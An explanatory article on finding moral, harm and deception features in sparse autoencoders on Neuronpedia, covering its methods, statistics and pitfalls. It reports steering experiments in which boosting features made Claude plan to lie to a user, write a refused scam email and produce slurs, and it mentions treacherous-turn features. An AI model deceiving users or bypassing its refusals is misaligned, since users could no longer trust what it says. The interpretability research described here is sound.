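# Crowd exploration of moral and harm features on Neuronpedia

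## What is Neuronpedia, and what does a moral feature on it look like?

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website where anyone can look inside a language model without owning the hardware to run one. It catalogues tens of millions of "features", which are patterns that researchers have identified in the internal workings of models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. A typical feature has its own page with a short label and a few statistics. Many labels concern computer code, while others mention morality, harm or lying. Researchers and hobbyists have searched for moral and harm labels, tested those features on their own sentences, and strengthened or weakened the features to see how a model's replies change.

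### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the residual stream as the bottleneck through which information passes from earlier layers to all later ones, which makes it a natural place to look for the information the model is using. The values a model computes at a given layer are called its activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the residual stream holds 2,304 numbers for each token.

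Those numbers rarely mean anything individually. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single position in the list responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model needs to represent more concepts than it has positions, so it stores each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the positions, and lets the directions overlap. This works because the model uses only a few concepts at once. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a Google DeepMind announcement for general readers, gives the example of a model that draws on relativity when the subject is Einstein and on eggs when the subject is omelettes, but probably not on relativity for omelettes.

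A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the activations x at one place in the model and rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Its encoder first computes a strength for every entry i:

f_i = σ(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a learned vector as long as x, the product e_i · x measures how well the activations match it, and b_i is a learned constant. The function σ turns weak matches into zeros. In the Gemma SAEs it is a function called JumpReLU, which leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold learned for that entry and otherwise returns zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from whatever is left:

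x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M + c

Each d_i is a fixed vector, c is a constant vector, and M is the number of entries, usually many times the length of x. Training adjusts all these values to keep two costs low together, the error of the copy and the number of entries in use:

cost = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of entries with f_i above zero)

A larger λ makes each active entry more expensive and so forces a sparser description.

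Each entry in this list is a feature. A feature fires on a token when its strength f_i is above zero, and its decoder direction is the vector d_i. The full list is the SAE's dictionary. No one specifies the concepts in advance, and the features have no names when training ends.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reading a feature. The encoder view concerns which inputs activate the feature and how strongly, while the decoder view concerns the direction it contributes. The encoder vector e_i and decoder vector d_i are identical at the start of training but can diverge, so knowing what activates a feature is not enough to know what it adds to the model.

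Neuronpedia's feature pages and most informal writing call an SAE's entries "features". Lieberum and colleagues call them "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the model itself supposedly uses, because the match between the two is a hypothesis. The rebuilt x̂ is also an imperfect copy of the real activations. When Lieberum and colleagues substituted it for them, the model's predictions got worse, and consistently more so in the residual stream than elsewhere. Some of what the model represents therefore lies outside the dictionary, so failing to find a "betrayal" feature is weak evidence that the model has no representation of betrayal.

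### The site and its main collections

Neuronpedia now offers more than its catalogue of SAE features. According to its *Introduction*, as of November 2026, visitors can also browse 8.6 million individual neurons in ten models and more than 36,000 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They can steer a model, changing its output by adding a feature's direction while it writes, and draw graphs of the internal steps behind an answer. Newer tools translate activations into plain English, list the concepts active at each token, or track how far a chatbot drifts from its assistant persona. All of these tools are available in a browser or through a programming interface. The home page offers search over 50 million features and other vectors, either by the meaning of their labels or by running a text through a model and ranking the ones that activate.

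Four SAE collections matter most for moral and harm features. The oldest covers GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose residual stream holds only 768 numbers. Joseph Bloom released it in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), with a browsable copy on Neuronpedia. It has 12 SAEs of about 25,000 features each, according to its model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*. Gemma Scope followed in the summer of 2024, with more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, many of them probably overlapping. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B version. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 to make it, which few outsiders could have done. Llama Scope, from He and colleagues, has 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features.

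Those three collections cover base models almost exclusively. A base model continues text and has not been trained to give advice or refuse harmful requests, so a "harm" feature found in one cannot come from such training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also covers chat models. It includes all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions, with dictionaries of up to a million features. The demonstration on Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* page (2025) focuses on safety-relevant features in the largest chat model. The site has since added SAEs for newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

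### Feature 3614, line by line

A good example is feature 3614 in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* defines a feature's identifier as the model, the SAE and the feature's index, so this one is gemma-2-2b@13-gemmascope-res-16k:3614. The middle part means that the SAE reads the residual stream ("res") after layer 13 and has a dictionary of 16,384 entries. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 13 is the fourteenth of 26. The index is only the feature's position in this dictionary, so feature 3614 in any other dictionary is unrelated.

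Neuronpedia's page for the feature begins with its label, "concepts related to ethics and moral values". A note beneath credits the label to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and carries the tag "oai_token-act-pair". Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* describes this as an OpenAI method that Johnny Lin, the site's founder, modified. The model is given passages on which the feature fires, with the strength at each token, and proposes a description. The label is therefore a guess about what activates the feature (its encoder side). Users can vote on a label or add their own.

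Two lists of tokens appear below it, under the headings "positive logits" and "negative logits". A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The lists come from multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to convert its final residual stream into logits. The tokens that feature 3614 promotes most are " moral" at 1.14 and " Moral" at 1.04, followed by other spellings of the same word, " ethics" at 0.98, " morals", " morality" and " ethical". (The leading space marks the start of a new word.) The tokens it suppresses most, such as " inacces", " excitedly" and " adieu", have no visible theme.

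These lists belong to the decoder side, which here matches the encoder side. The feature pushes the model towards words about ethics and, if its label is right, fires on text about ethics. The scores cover only the direct route from layer 13 to the output. In the real model, the stream passes through twelve more layers, which may amplify the feature's contribution, cancel it or use it for something else. The scores also have no common scale across models, and work best as a ranking within one page.

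The activation density comes next. It is the share of tokens in a reference dataset on which the feature fires at all, here 0.281%, or about one in 356. The dataset has 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text collection, with the copyrighted parts left out. The feature therefore fired on roughly 13,000 of about 4.7 million tokens.

Neuronpedia also has a feature from GPT-2 Small labelled "instances of the word 'moral' and its variations", with a density of 0.023%, a twelfth of 3614's. The comparison is rough because the models and dictionaries differ, but it suggests that 3614 fires on a good deal besides the moral words themselves. It might fire on words near them, on talk of duty and values, or at low strength on text that has nothing to do with ethics, but density alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

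A feature's page also shows its top-activating examples, which are the passages from the reference dataset on which the feature fires most strongly, with the strength at each token. The page for another feature lists the word "tests" at 7.61 in a passage that goes on to mention rhino poaching. Archived copies of feature pages can be missing these examples. One copy of the page for 3614 shows "No Known Activations" in their place, probably because the examples had not loaded when someone saved it. The feature does fire, since its density is 0.281%. For a feature that never fired, Neuronpedia shows a density of 0.000% and adds a full sentence to that effect.

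Even a complete set of examples shows only the feature's strongest activations. A few dozen passages can look uniform while the thousands of weaker activations are a mixture. The post that launched the SAE platform, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, says that such examples "can be misleading" and offers the test box as the remedy. A user types any text into the box, the site runs the model and the SAE on it, and the feature's strength appears on each token. The post demonstrates this with a GPT-2 Small feature that seems to concern Star Wars, which activates on the names in a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine. A harder test would add sentences on which the feature should not activate. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, a button beside the test box lets users steer with the feature.

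Neuronpedia lists other moral features for Gemma 2 2B besides feature 3614. Feature 9147, at layer 3, has a label nearly identical to that of 3614 and a higher score for " moral" (2.48). Feature 6410, at layer 2, promotes " moral" along with fragments of computer code such as "BindingResult". Each layer has its own SAE and the residual stream carries information forward, so the same concept can appear in several layers. Anyone who reports on one moral feature in this model has therefore chosen it from several.

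### Three claims inside the phrase "moral feature"

Someone who posts a link to 3614 and writes that Gemma has a moral feature could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest reading is that the feature fires on words about morality. The label and promoted tokens on the page for 3614 support this fairly well, although the density suggests that the description is incomplete. Firing on these words doesn't imply that the model is judging anything. For example, the Pile contains many biomedical papers, and a feature for ethics words would presumably fire when one of them reports approval from an ethics committee. On the output side, the GPT-2 Small feature likewise promotes both " moral" (3.24) and " immoral" (1.84), which share a subject but express opposite verdicts.

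People who get excited about such a feature usually think it reflects moral judgement, meaning that it tracks the moral character of what a text describes even when no moral word appears. For example, the sentence "He told his mother the money had gone to the hospital, and spent it at the races" describes a lie and a betrayal in ordinary words. A feature that tracked wrongdoing should fire on that sentence, and less on a matching one in which the son does pay the hospital. It should also stay quiet on the word "moral" in "moral support". The label, the promoted tokens and the density of 3614 give no evidence about any of this. Anyone can enter such pairs in the test box, but one pair proves little, because two sentences always differ in more than their morality.

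Another claim is that the feature changes what the model does. A feature can reliably track a property of the text while later layers make little use of it, so it would be useful for reading the model but not for changing it. The lists of tokens a feature promotes give a first hint about its effects, and on some pages they do not match the label at all. In Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia labels feature 11448 at layer 15 "phrases that examine moral or ethical implications", yet the tokens it promotes most are " nor", " Nor" and " Nope". Feature 11388 at layer 20, which Neuronpedia labels "elements related to moral and ethical dilemmas", promotes " personally", " I" and " balance". This may be because people who have just laid out a dilemma often go on to give an opinion, but this is a guess. In the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, the list for a feature that Neuronpedia labels "safety and harm" starts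 with the Hindi and Urdu words for "was", followed by " destru" and, a little lower, "horror".

A label can be correct despite mismatches like these, because a label written from firing passages describes when a feature fires, while the token list describes one of its effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that scoring features by the effects of intervening on them accounts for some features that other methods miss. Intervening on a moral feature may also change a model's words but not its conduct. For example, turning up 3614 might make Gemma write "ethical" more often without changing its advice. Supporting the stronger version of the effect claim would require showing that the intervention changes the model's choices in a moral direction, and that an equally large push along some unrelated direction does not produce the same result.

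## Who explores moral and harm features there, and what record do they leave?

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the individual neurons of GPT-2 Small, and soon turned it into a game in which anyone could explain them. Visitors can still add to the site, but language models now write almost all of its labels. People who look for features about morality, harm and deception tend to publish their findings in forums and papers rather than on the site.

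### From a game to a catalogue

The game showed players one neuron at a time, along with the passages on which it fired most strongly. Players either voted for an existing explanation or tried to write a better one. A language model then scored each new explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Each score cost about $0.24, according to Lin, who paid for the scoring personally and at first limited players to three new explanations a day. Later versions had pixel art, leaderboards and a shop.

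Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The comparison favors the players because they could see the existing explanations before writing their own and could skip any neuron, so they probably wrote most often where GPT-4 had done badly.

The scores also had problems, which Lin listed among the game's main flaws when it opened to the public. The scoring often ignored context. If a neuron fired on "cat" only after a colour, as in "blue cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" could still score higher than the correct one. Such scoring would be little help in distinguishing moral words from moral judgement. Early players also remarked that most of the neurons seemed to respond to grammar or to particular words, so there was little moral content to explain in any case.

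Lin closed the game in early 2024 after deciding that it served only one part of one research question. The site shifted to SAE research under the direction of Joseph Bloom, who had trained the GPT-2 Small dictionaries. The relaunch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, reports more than 600,000 feature pages. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the labels, which the post describes as "not currently amazing".

In March 2025 Lin made the code open source and released the site's data, which by then covered 11 models and included over 50 million explanations. Players of the game had written at most about one in 5,000 of them.

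Neuronpedia advertised "1.3M Community Explanations" in a November 2026 headline on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. That is 130 times as many as the game produced, and the phrase probably doesn't mean that people wrote them by hand. Neuronpedia also uses the heading "Community" on its home page for whole datasets, including its own collection of neurons.

### Anthropic's list of safety features

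People had a reason to search these catalogues for deception and harm features after May 2024, when Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a long list of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model then in public use. The largest had about 34 million features, including ones for deception, manipulation, secrecy, slurs, gender bias, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. One feature responded to "treacherous turns", in which someone gains trust and then betrays it, and another to people biding their time and hiding their strength.

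In the experiments that drew attention, Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature at several times its highest recorded strength. With the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. With the scam feature turned up, it wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. A feature for hatred and slurs, at 20 times its maximum, made it alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it.

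Another experiment steered Claude toward honesty. When a user asks Claude to forget a word, it agrees, although it can't delete text from the conversation. Templeton and colleagues looked at which features were active just before this false answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set this feature to twice its maximum strength, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. This result comes closest to a practical use, but it concerns a single prompt.

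Templeton and colleagues attached several cautions to the list, and these apply equally to anything found on Neuronpedia:

- A model that knows about lies need not be able to lie, and one that is able to lie need not do so in practice. The features are unsurprising, because the training text is full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots.
- The existence of a feature shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how dangerous a model is. What matters more is when the feature activates.
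- Forcing a hateful feature on doesn't show that the model would say hateful things in normal operation.
- None of the experiments established that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

They also found that features for destructive AI and for moral agency were active when a user asked Claude about itself. They point out that a model might use a concept of harmful AI simply to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless.

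The published examples support this caution. Several of the passages that most strongly activate the "treacherous turns" feature are complaints about companies, such as a platform that fills up with advertisements once it dominates its market. These passages describe betrayal by people and businesses, and the feature may or may not also activate when Claude itself betrays someone.

Templeton and colleagues could check that strong activations of a few simple features matched their descriptions. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, which is what a lie detector would need.

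### Who uses the site now

Outsiders could read about these features but could not run Claude 3 Sonnet to test them. Gemma Scope, released ten weeks later, was an open alternative with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind (2024) hoped that other researchers would use it to work on problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

Laboratories remain the largest suppliers of material. Besides Google DeepMind, the home page lists releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and the interpretability company Goodfire. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data to make Gemma Scope 2, far more than a hobbyist could store. But individuals can make smaller releases. One researcher, David Chanin, is credited with five of the 37 releases on the home page, and university groups at Fudan and Stanford have contributed others.

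Academics can use the site without opening a feature page, because its programming interface, available since March 2024, returns labels and activations directly to their own code. In a November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, the Neuronpedia team announced support for a large Llama model "just in time for your ICLR rebuttals". Rebuttals are authors' replies to reviewers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, so some users evidently needed extra experiments quickly.

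Independent researchers both use features from the site and contribute new ones. The same update highlights a study by Giuseppe Birardi, who automated the interpretation of features with prompts about US state capitals and reported it in a preprint and a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The update also announces features more closely related to morality, which Andy Arditi and a co-author named Chen found while reproducing work on a "misaligned persona", a harmful character that a chatbot can take on. Visitors can browse these features in a Llama and a Qwen model and use them to steer the Llama model.

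Hobbyists are the hardest group to describe because feature pages don't distinguish them from professionals. Lin first looked for players on LessWrong, and amateurs still post their findings on forums like it. Some probably find Neuronpedia through material written for the public. Google PAIR's explainer by Hussein and colleagues, for example, ends with an embedded Neuronpedia demonstration and encourages readers to steer the model themselves.

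The site's own team also built a prototype called "Safety Dashboards", which Lin described in 2025. It adapted the steering page for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Lin wrote that it "could have been easily extended" to topics such as deception and violence, which suggests that no one had extended it.

### What a visitor can leave behind

Visitors can add labels, vote on them and post comments. They can also ask a language model to write another label, which adds their username to the page but none of their own words. Lin tried out labelling soon after adding Bloom's dictionaries to the site, describing a feature as being about Star Wars, and GPT-4 gave the description a score of 96.

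Lists require more thought. According to Neuronpedia's *Lists & Embed Lists*, a list has a title, an optional description and a note for each feature, and it can combine features from different models. Someone could use one to collect every deception feature they had tested, with the result beside each. A "quick list" exists only as a long web address, so it leaves no record on the site.

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) says that the site may publicly credit votes and labels to a username and may export contributions for researchers. Most other activity is private. The site stores searches and steering results, but other people can't browse them unless the user shares a link. It doesn't store the result when someone types a sentence into a feature's test box.

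A moral label is most likely to fail in the test box. A visitor might enter ten sentences about lies, find that a "deception" feature doesn't activate on eight of them, and close the page. The next visitor would see the same label with no sign of a problem, but a single striking example is easy to share.

### A count of stored feature pages

Stored copies of feature pages give a rough idea of how often people leave a record. The table covers 17 features about morality, deception or prejudice that have a copy showing both the list and comment lines. Two copies lack the label, so the subject of those features is inferred from the words they promote.

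| Copy saved | Feature | Subject | In a list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2025 | GPT-2 Small, layer 5, 628 | morality | no |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemma 2 9B chat, layer 20, 12748 | deception | no |
| 27 November 2025 | Gemma 2B chat, layer 12, 297 | ethics in economics | no |
| 28 January 2026 | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | slurs and prejudice (no label) | no |
| 8 February 2026 | Llama 3 8B chat, layer 25, 23610 | falsehood | no |
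| 19 February 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 20, 11388 | moral dilemmas | no |
| 23 February 2026 | GPT-2 Small, layer 0, 6108 | ethics | no |
| 18 March 2026 | GPT-2 Small, layer 5, 9531 | trickery | no |
| 19 April 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 17, 57275 | deception | no |
| 14 May 2026 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 2875 | moral dilemmas | yes |
| 24 May 2026 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 10793 | ethics and morality | yes |
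| 26 May 2026 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 1, 46286 | "lie" | no |
| 14 June 2026 | Gemma 3 27B chat, layer 34, 15809 | lying | no |
| 22 June 2026 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 0, 14905 | morality | no |
| 23 June 2026 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 0, 2858 | deception | no |
| 29 June 2026 | Llama 3 8B chat, layer 25, 42303 | lies (no label) | no |
| 2 August 2026 | GPT-2 Small, layer 6, 12483 | deception | no |

None of the 17 features has a comment, and two are in a list. Language models wrote every label on the 15 pages that show one.

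Copies of another 21 pages show who wrote the labels but not the list or comment lines:

| Subject | Copies saved |
|---|---|
| Violence | 23 November 2025; 6 February, 23 April, 4 May, 13 May and 15 August 2026 |
| Morality and sin | 23 December 2025; 12 April, 20 April and 22 July 2026 |
| Fairness | 15 February, 28 April, 9 May and 8 August 2026 |
| Lying | 21 September 2025; 11 March and 21 May 2026 |
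| Race and racism | 31 December 2025; 6 May 2026 |
| Refusal and harmful content | 26 August 2025; 7 May 2026 |

Language models wrote all of these labels as well, so 36 pages have no human label. On two of them, a named user had requested an additional machine-written label. One of these two features, in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, was originally labeled "harmful, unethical, illegal content". The label Neuronpedia generated at the user's request describes text about safety restrictions and refusals to produce such material. The two labels would lead a researcher to expect quite different things from the feature, and the page records no human judgment about which is right.

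Human labels exist elsewhere on the site. A page for a GPT-2 Small neuron, saved on 7 May 2026, has a machine-written label about emotional words and relationships. Below it is a label uploaded by a user, "items in a comma separated list especially the second item in lists of three". If the user is right, the neuron responds to punctuation and position, and the emotional theme is coincidental in the examples. A correction like this would be valuable on a moral feature.

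The two features in a list have the same list name, "moral_agent", and come from the same dictionary, so one person may have chosen both. One promotes " moral" and " ethics", which fits its label. The other is labeled "dialogue related to moral dilemmas and consequences of actions", but the words it promotes most include " Hero", " quirk" and " Izuku". Izuku is the main character of *My Hero Academia*, a Japanese comic in which superpowers are called quirks. The feature may well have more to do with superhero stories than with moral dilemmas, so its place in the list is weak evidence that anyone checked more than its label.

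The sample is not random, and it is too small for precise estimates. Copies exist only of pages that a person or a program happened to save, and each copy misses anything added later. Even in a random sample, finding no human labels on 36 pages would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and finding no comments on 17 pages would be compatible with a rate of up to about 16%.

The copies may also be incomplete. Many lack their activation examples, as the copy for feature 3614 did, so "No Comments" could be a similar loading failure. No copy shows a comment or a vote count, including the one with the human label. The evidence on labels is stronger because the copies show which model wrote each one, and this evidence is consistent with the site's own totals. At most one explanation in 5,000 was written by a player, so 36 pages would probably contain none.

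## How do people find a moral or harm feature?

Neuronpedia offers four ways to look for a feature. A visitor can search the labels, run a text through a model and rank the features that fire, list the strongest features on each token, or start from one feature and follow others that point in a similar direction. People who write their own code can also compare matched sentences, or take apart a vector that already changes a model's behavior. All of these methods turn up candidates easily, which makes it hard to judge how useful each candidate is.

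### Searching the labels

Neuronpedia's label search matches words by meaning. A search for "cat" also finds "feline" and "tabby", according to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms. When someone types "betrayal", an OpenAI model converts the word into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the site returns the features whose labels have the closest embeddings to that of "betrayal". Users can limit the search to one release, model or SAE.

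This is the quickest method and needs no knowledge of the models. But it never runs a model, so its results depend entirely on the labels. If gpt-4o-mini had described a betrayal feature as "dialogue between family members", a search for "betrayal" would probably miss it. The search also misses features that have no label. When Lin released the site's 50 million or so labels in March 2025, the site had over 60 million features and other vectors, so millions of them probably had no label.

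Repeating an old search may also give a different list, because Neuronpedia rewrote many Gemma Scope labels with a new method in November 2025. For the small dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, the rewrite covered five layers between 16 and 24, but not layer 13, which contains the "ethics" feature 3614. A search for "ethics" in this model therefore compares labels written with different methods.

### Running a text through the model

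"Search via inference" finds features by their activations rather than their labels, so it can uncover a feature with a bad label or none at all. The user enters a passage, and Neuronpedia runs the model and ranks the features by their highest activation on any token. Users can also select particular layers, or rank features by their total activation on selected tokens.

But a passage about betrayal is also about many other things. For the earlier example of the son who lies to his mother and spends the money at the races, the top results might well be features for mothers, money and horses. Neuronpedia's own example, a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*, has the same problem. When the ranking counts only the two words of the title, the first result is a feature that activates on "Great".

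A strongly active feature may also matter little to the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five whose removal had the largest effect on the answer, but ranked only 97th and 70th by activation. Anyone who read only the first page of results would have missed both features, though Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

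*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a variant that lists the top features for each token separately. This helps when a sentence's moral point only becomes clear at the end, because the user can look at the last word alone. The tool can also hide features above a chosen density and the marker that opens every text, whose activations are often large enough to obscure the rest.

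The density filter could remove the general moral features people are searching for, since a feature for wrongdoing should fire more often than one for perjury. Lin ran into a similar problem when looking for a feature for words that start with "z", and raised the density limit to find it. Lin then tested the feature on 427 such words from a Scrabble list, and it fired on all of them. Few moral features have had a test like this, partly because no one publishes a complete list of examples for a concept like betrayal. In the post, Lin doesn't mention testing words that start with other letters, which would show whether the feature is specific to "z".

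The per-token tool covers one dictionary at a time, so searching every layer of Gemma 2 2B takes at least 26 runs. Some dictionaries don't support searches by text.

### Following similar directions

Someone who already has a promising feature can look for its neighbors. A panel on some feature pages lists the features with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree:

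cos(d_i, d_j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

The value is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers have also used this measure to rank features against concept vectors for moral ideas.

Templeton and colleagues explored the neighborhood of a feature for inner conflict in Claude. Features for balancing trade-offs were near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, while features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were further away. A visitor could therefore get from "conflict" to "guilt" without thinking to search for guilt. But if the starting feature's label is misleading, its neighbors may lead the visitor further in the wrong direction.

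The panel also compares a feature only with others in the same dictionary, so a page for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B doesn't show related features in other layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Lerner, Balcells and colleagues) compared adjacent layers and found that many features pass from one to the next, while some become more specialized. Ten "ethics" features in ten layers may therefore amount to one discovery.

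### Why a search almost always finds something

A similarity search always returns a top result, even if the model has no matching feature. Suppose one label in a million suits the word "treachery" by chance, although the feature has nothing to do with it. A search over 50 million labels would then return about 50 accidental matches. A good-sounding label is therefore very weak evidence that the model has a matching feature, and the evidence gets weaker as the catalogue grows.

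*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this kind of problem to a demonstration in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Similarly, SAEs produce features that look interpretable even in language models with random weights.

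The usual correction for multiple comparisons requires knowing how many someone made. Searches on Neuronpedia are private by default, so a reader who sees an impressive feature in a forum post can't tell whether it was the first one the poster tried or the fortieth.

The opposite error is also possible, because the dictionaries are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If the same rule held for Gemma, a dictionary of 16,384 features would include only concepts that appear at least once in about 16,000 tokens, and embezzlement is surely rarer. The model could still represent embezzlement through a combination of broader features, such as ones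 for money, trust and crime.

Larger dictionaries create another difficulty because they can split one concept into several features. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. If "deception" splits in the same way, someone who studies only one of those features might conclude that the model does not represent most lies.

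Search results also depend on which dictionary is searched. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's response from 2024, compared 22 published safety features from Anthropic's smallest dictionary with those published from the largest. Only seven had a counterpart, and the feature for betrayal and double-crossing did not. A commenter objected that Anthropic's lists were probably incomplete and bet that at least some of the missing features existed. The author agreed this was plausible, so the count may well be too low.

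Paulo and Belrose (2026) provide better evidence in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one case, SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared just 30% of their features. The exact figure may not apply to most of the moral features on Neuronpedia, which come from the residual stream. Still, someone who finds a single "betrayal" feature should at least check whether it also appears in a second SAE.

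### Ten pairs of sentences about murder

A feature is less likely to pass a search by accident if the search compares matched texts. Templeton and colleagues often looked for features that fired on every prompt in one set and on none in another. In March 2026 Matthias Murdych used Gemma Scope 2 to apply a similar idea to Gemma 3 27B, looking for features for a personal intent to murder rather than murder as a topic.

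Murdych started with the sentence "I unplugged his life support" and looked at the features active on its last token, because the model can't compute the full sentence's meaning before that token. Most of these features are unrelated to murder and might respond to unplugging, hospitals, the English language or short sentences in the past tense.

People can shorten the list by taking an intersection, which keeps only the features that are active on several sentences about the same thing. Adding "I silenced the witness" removes a feature for unplugging, since nothing is unplugged in that sentence. Features for English and for the structure the two sentences share remain.

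Subtraction deals with these. Murdych set the original sentence against "I unplugged his console" and subtracted the activations:

difference for feature i = f_i("I unplugged his life support") − f_i("I unplugged his console")

A feature for English or unplugging should be about equally active in both sentences, so its difference should be near zero. A feature for killing should keep most of its activation after the subtraction, but so should one for hospitals or illness, because life support differs from a games console in more than one way.

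Murdych therefore used ten such pairs, each in a different language, and kept the features the pairs shared. The two sentences in each pair were as similar as possible, but the pairs themselves varied as much as possible. Changing the language should exclude features tied to an English word, and changing the scene should exclude features tied to a setting such as a hospital.

An irrelevant feature is unlikely to pass all ten pairs by luck. If it had a one-in-ten chance of passing each pair, and the pairs were independent, it would pass all ten once in ten billion times. But the feature could still be activating on something else that the ten sentences about murder share. They presumably all involve death and a human victim, and all are more shocking than their harmless partners.

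They may not isolate personal intent either. Both sentences in the example begin with "I unplugged his", so subtraction removes features for things the speaker does. It would leave a general feature for killing as well as one for the speaker's wish to kill. Separating the two would take other contrasts, such as "The nurse unplugged his life support" or "I tripped over the cable of his life support". The original sentence may not describe a murder, since doctors and families sometimes withdraw life support lawfully.

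Murdych then steered Gemma with the selected features to make murder less likely. No steering strength brought the murder rate (presumably the share of replies in which Gemma chose to kill) close to zero without significantly increasing broken responses. Murdych attributes the broken responses to the model's size, because a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had stayed coherent in similar experiments. That comparison involves a different model and a different SAE, so size is only one possible cause. The selected features may also be needed for writing ordinary sentences, or steering Gemma that strongly with any feature may break its responses.

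Murdych doesn't report steering equally hard along an unrelated direction. That comparison would help separate these explanations and show whether the features reduce murder specifically, since murderous choices would also drop if steering reduced the model's output to gibberish. The post doesn't test the murder features on sentences outside the ten pairs, so it is unclear whether they would activate on a poisoning or stay inactive on a news report about one.

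Selecting features by comparing their activity on two kinds of text has done badly in a stricter test on another subject. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They took the top 100 in each of 22 setups, some of which used Gemma 3 models with Gemma Scope 2. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text with no reasoning in it. These tokens alone raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the setup.

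Ma and colleagues gave 248 of the remaining features to Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to write text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the features passed, but the test was harsh, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and a useful but imperfect feature would fail. The original contrast was also cruder than Murdych's, because worked solutions and web pages differ in style and vocabulary throughout. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the murder features, but the same test would suit those features well. For example, one could put the words "life support" into a list of hospital equipment and see whether the features activate.

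Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favor surface cues. They treat the activations on a reasoning text as a sum of two parts:

h = a v + b g

Here v is a fixed direction for a cue that keeps recurring, such as the word "wait", and g is random variation over k − 1 other directions, which stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. The SAE pays a penalty λ on the total strength of its features. The expected squared size of what it keeps from the varied part is then at most

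b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

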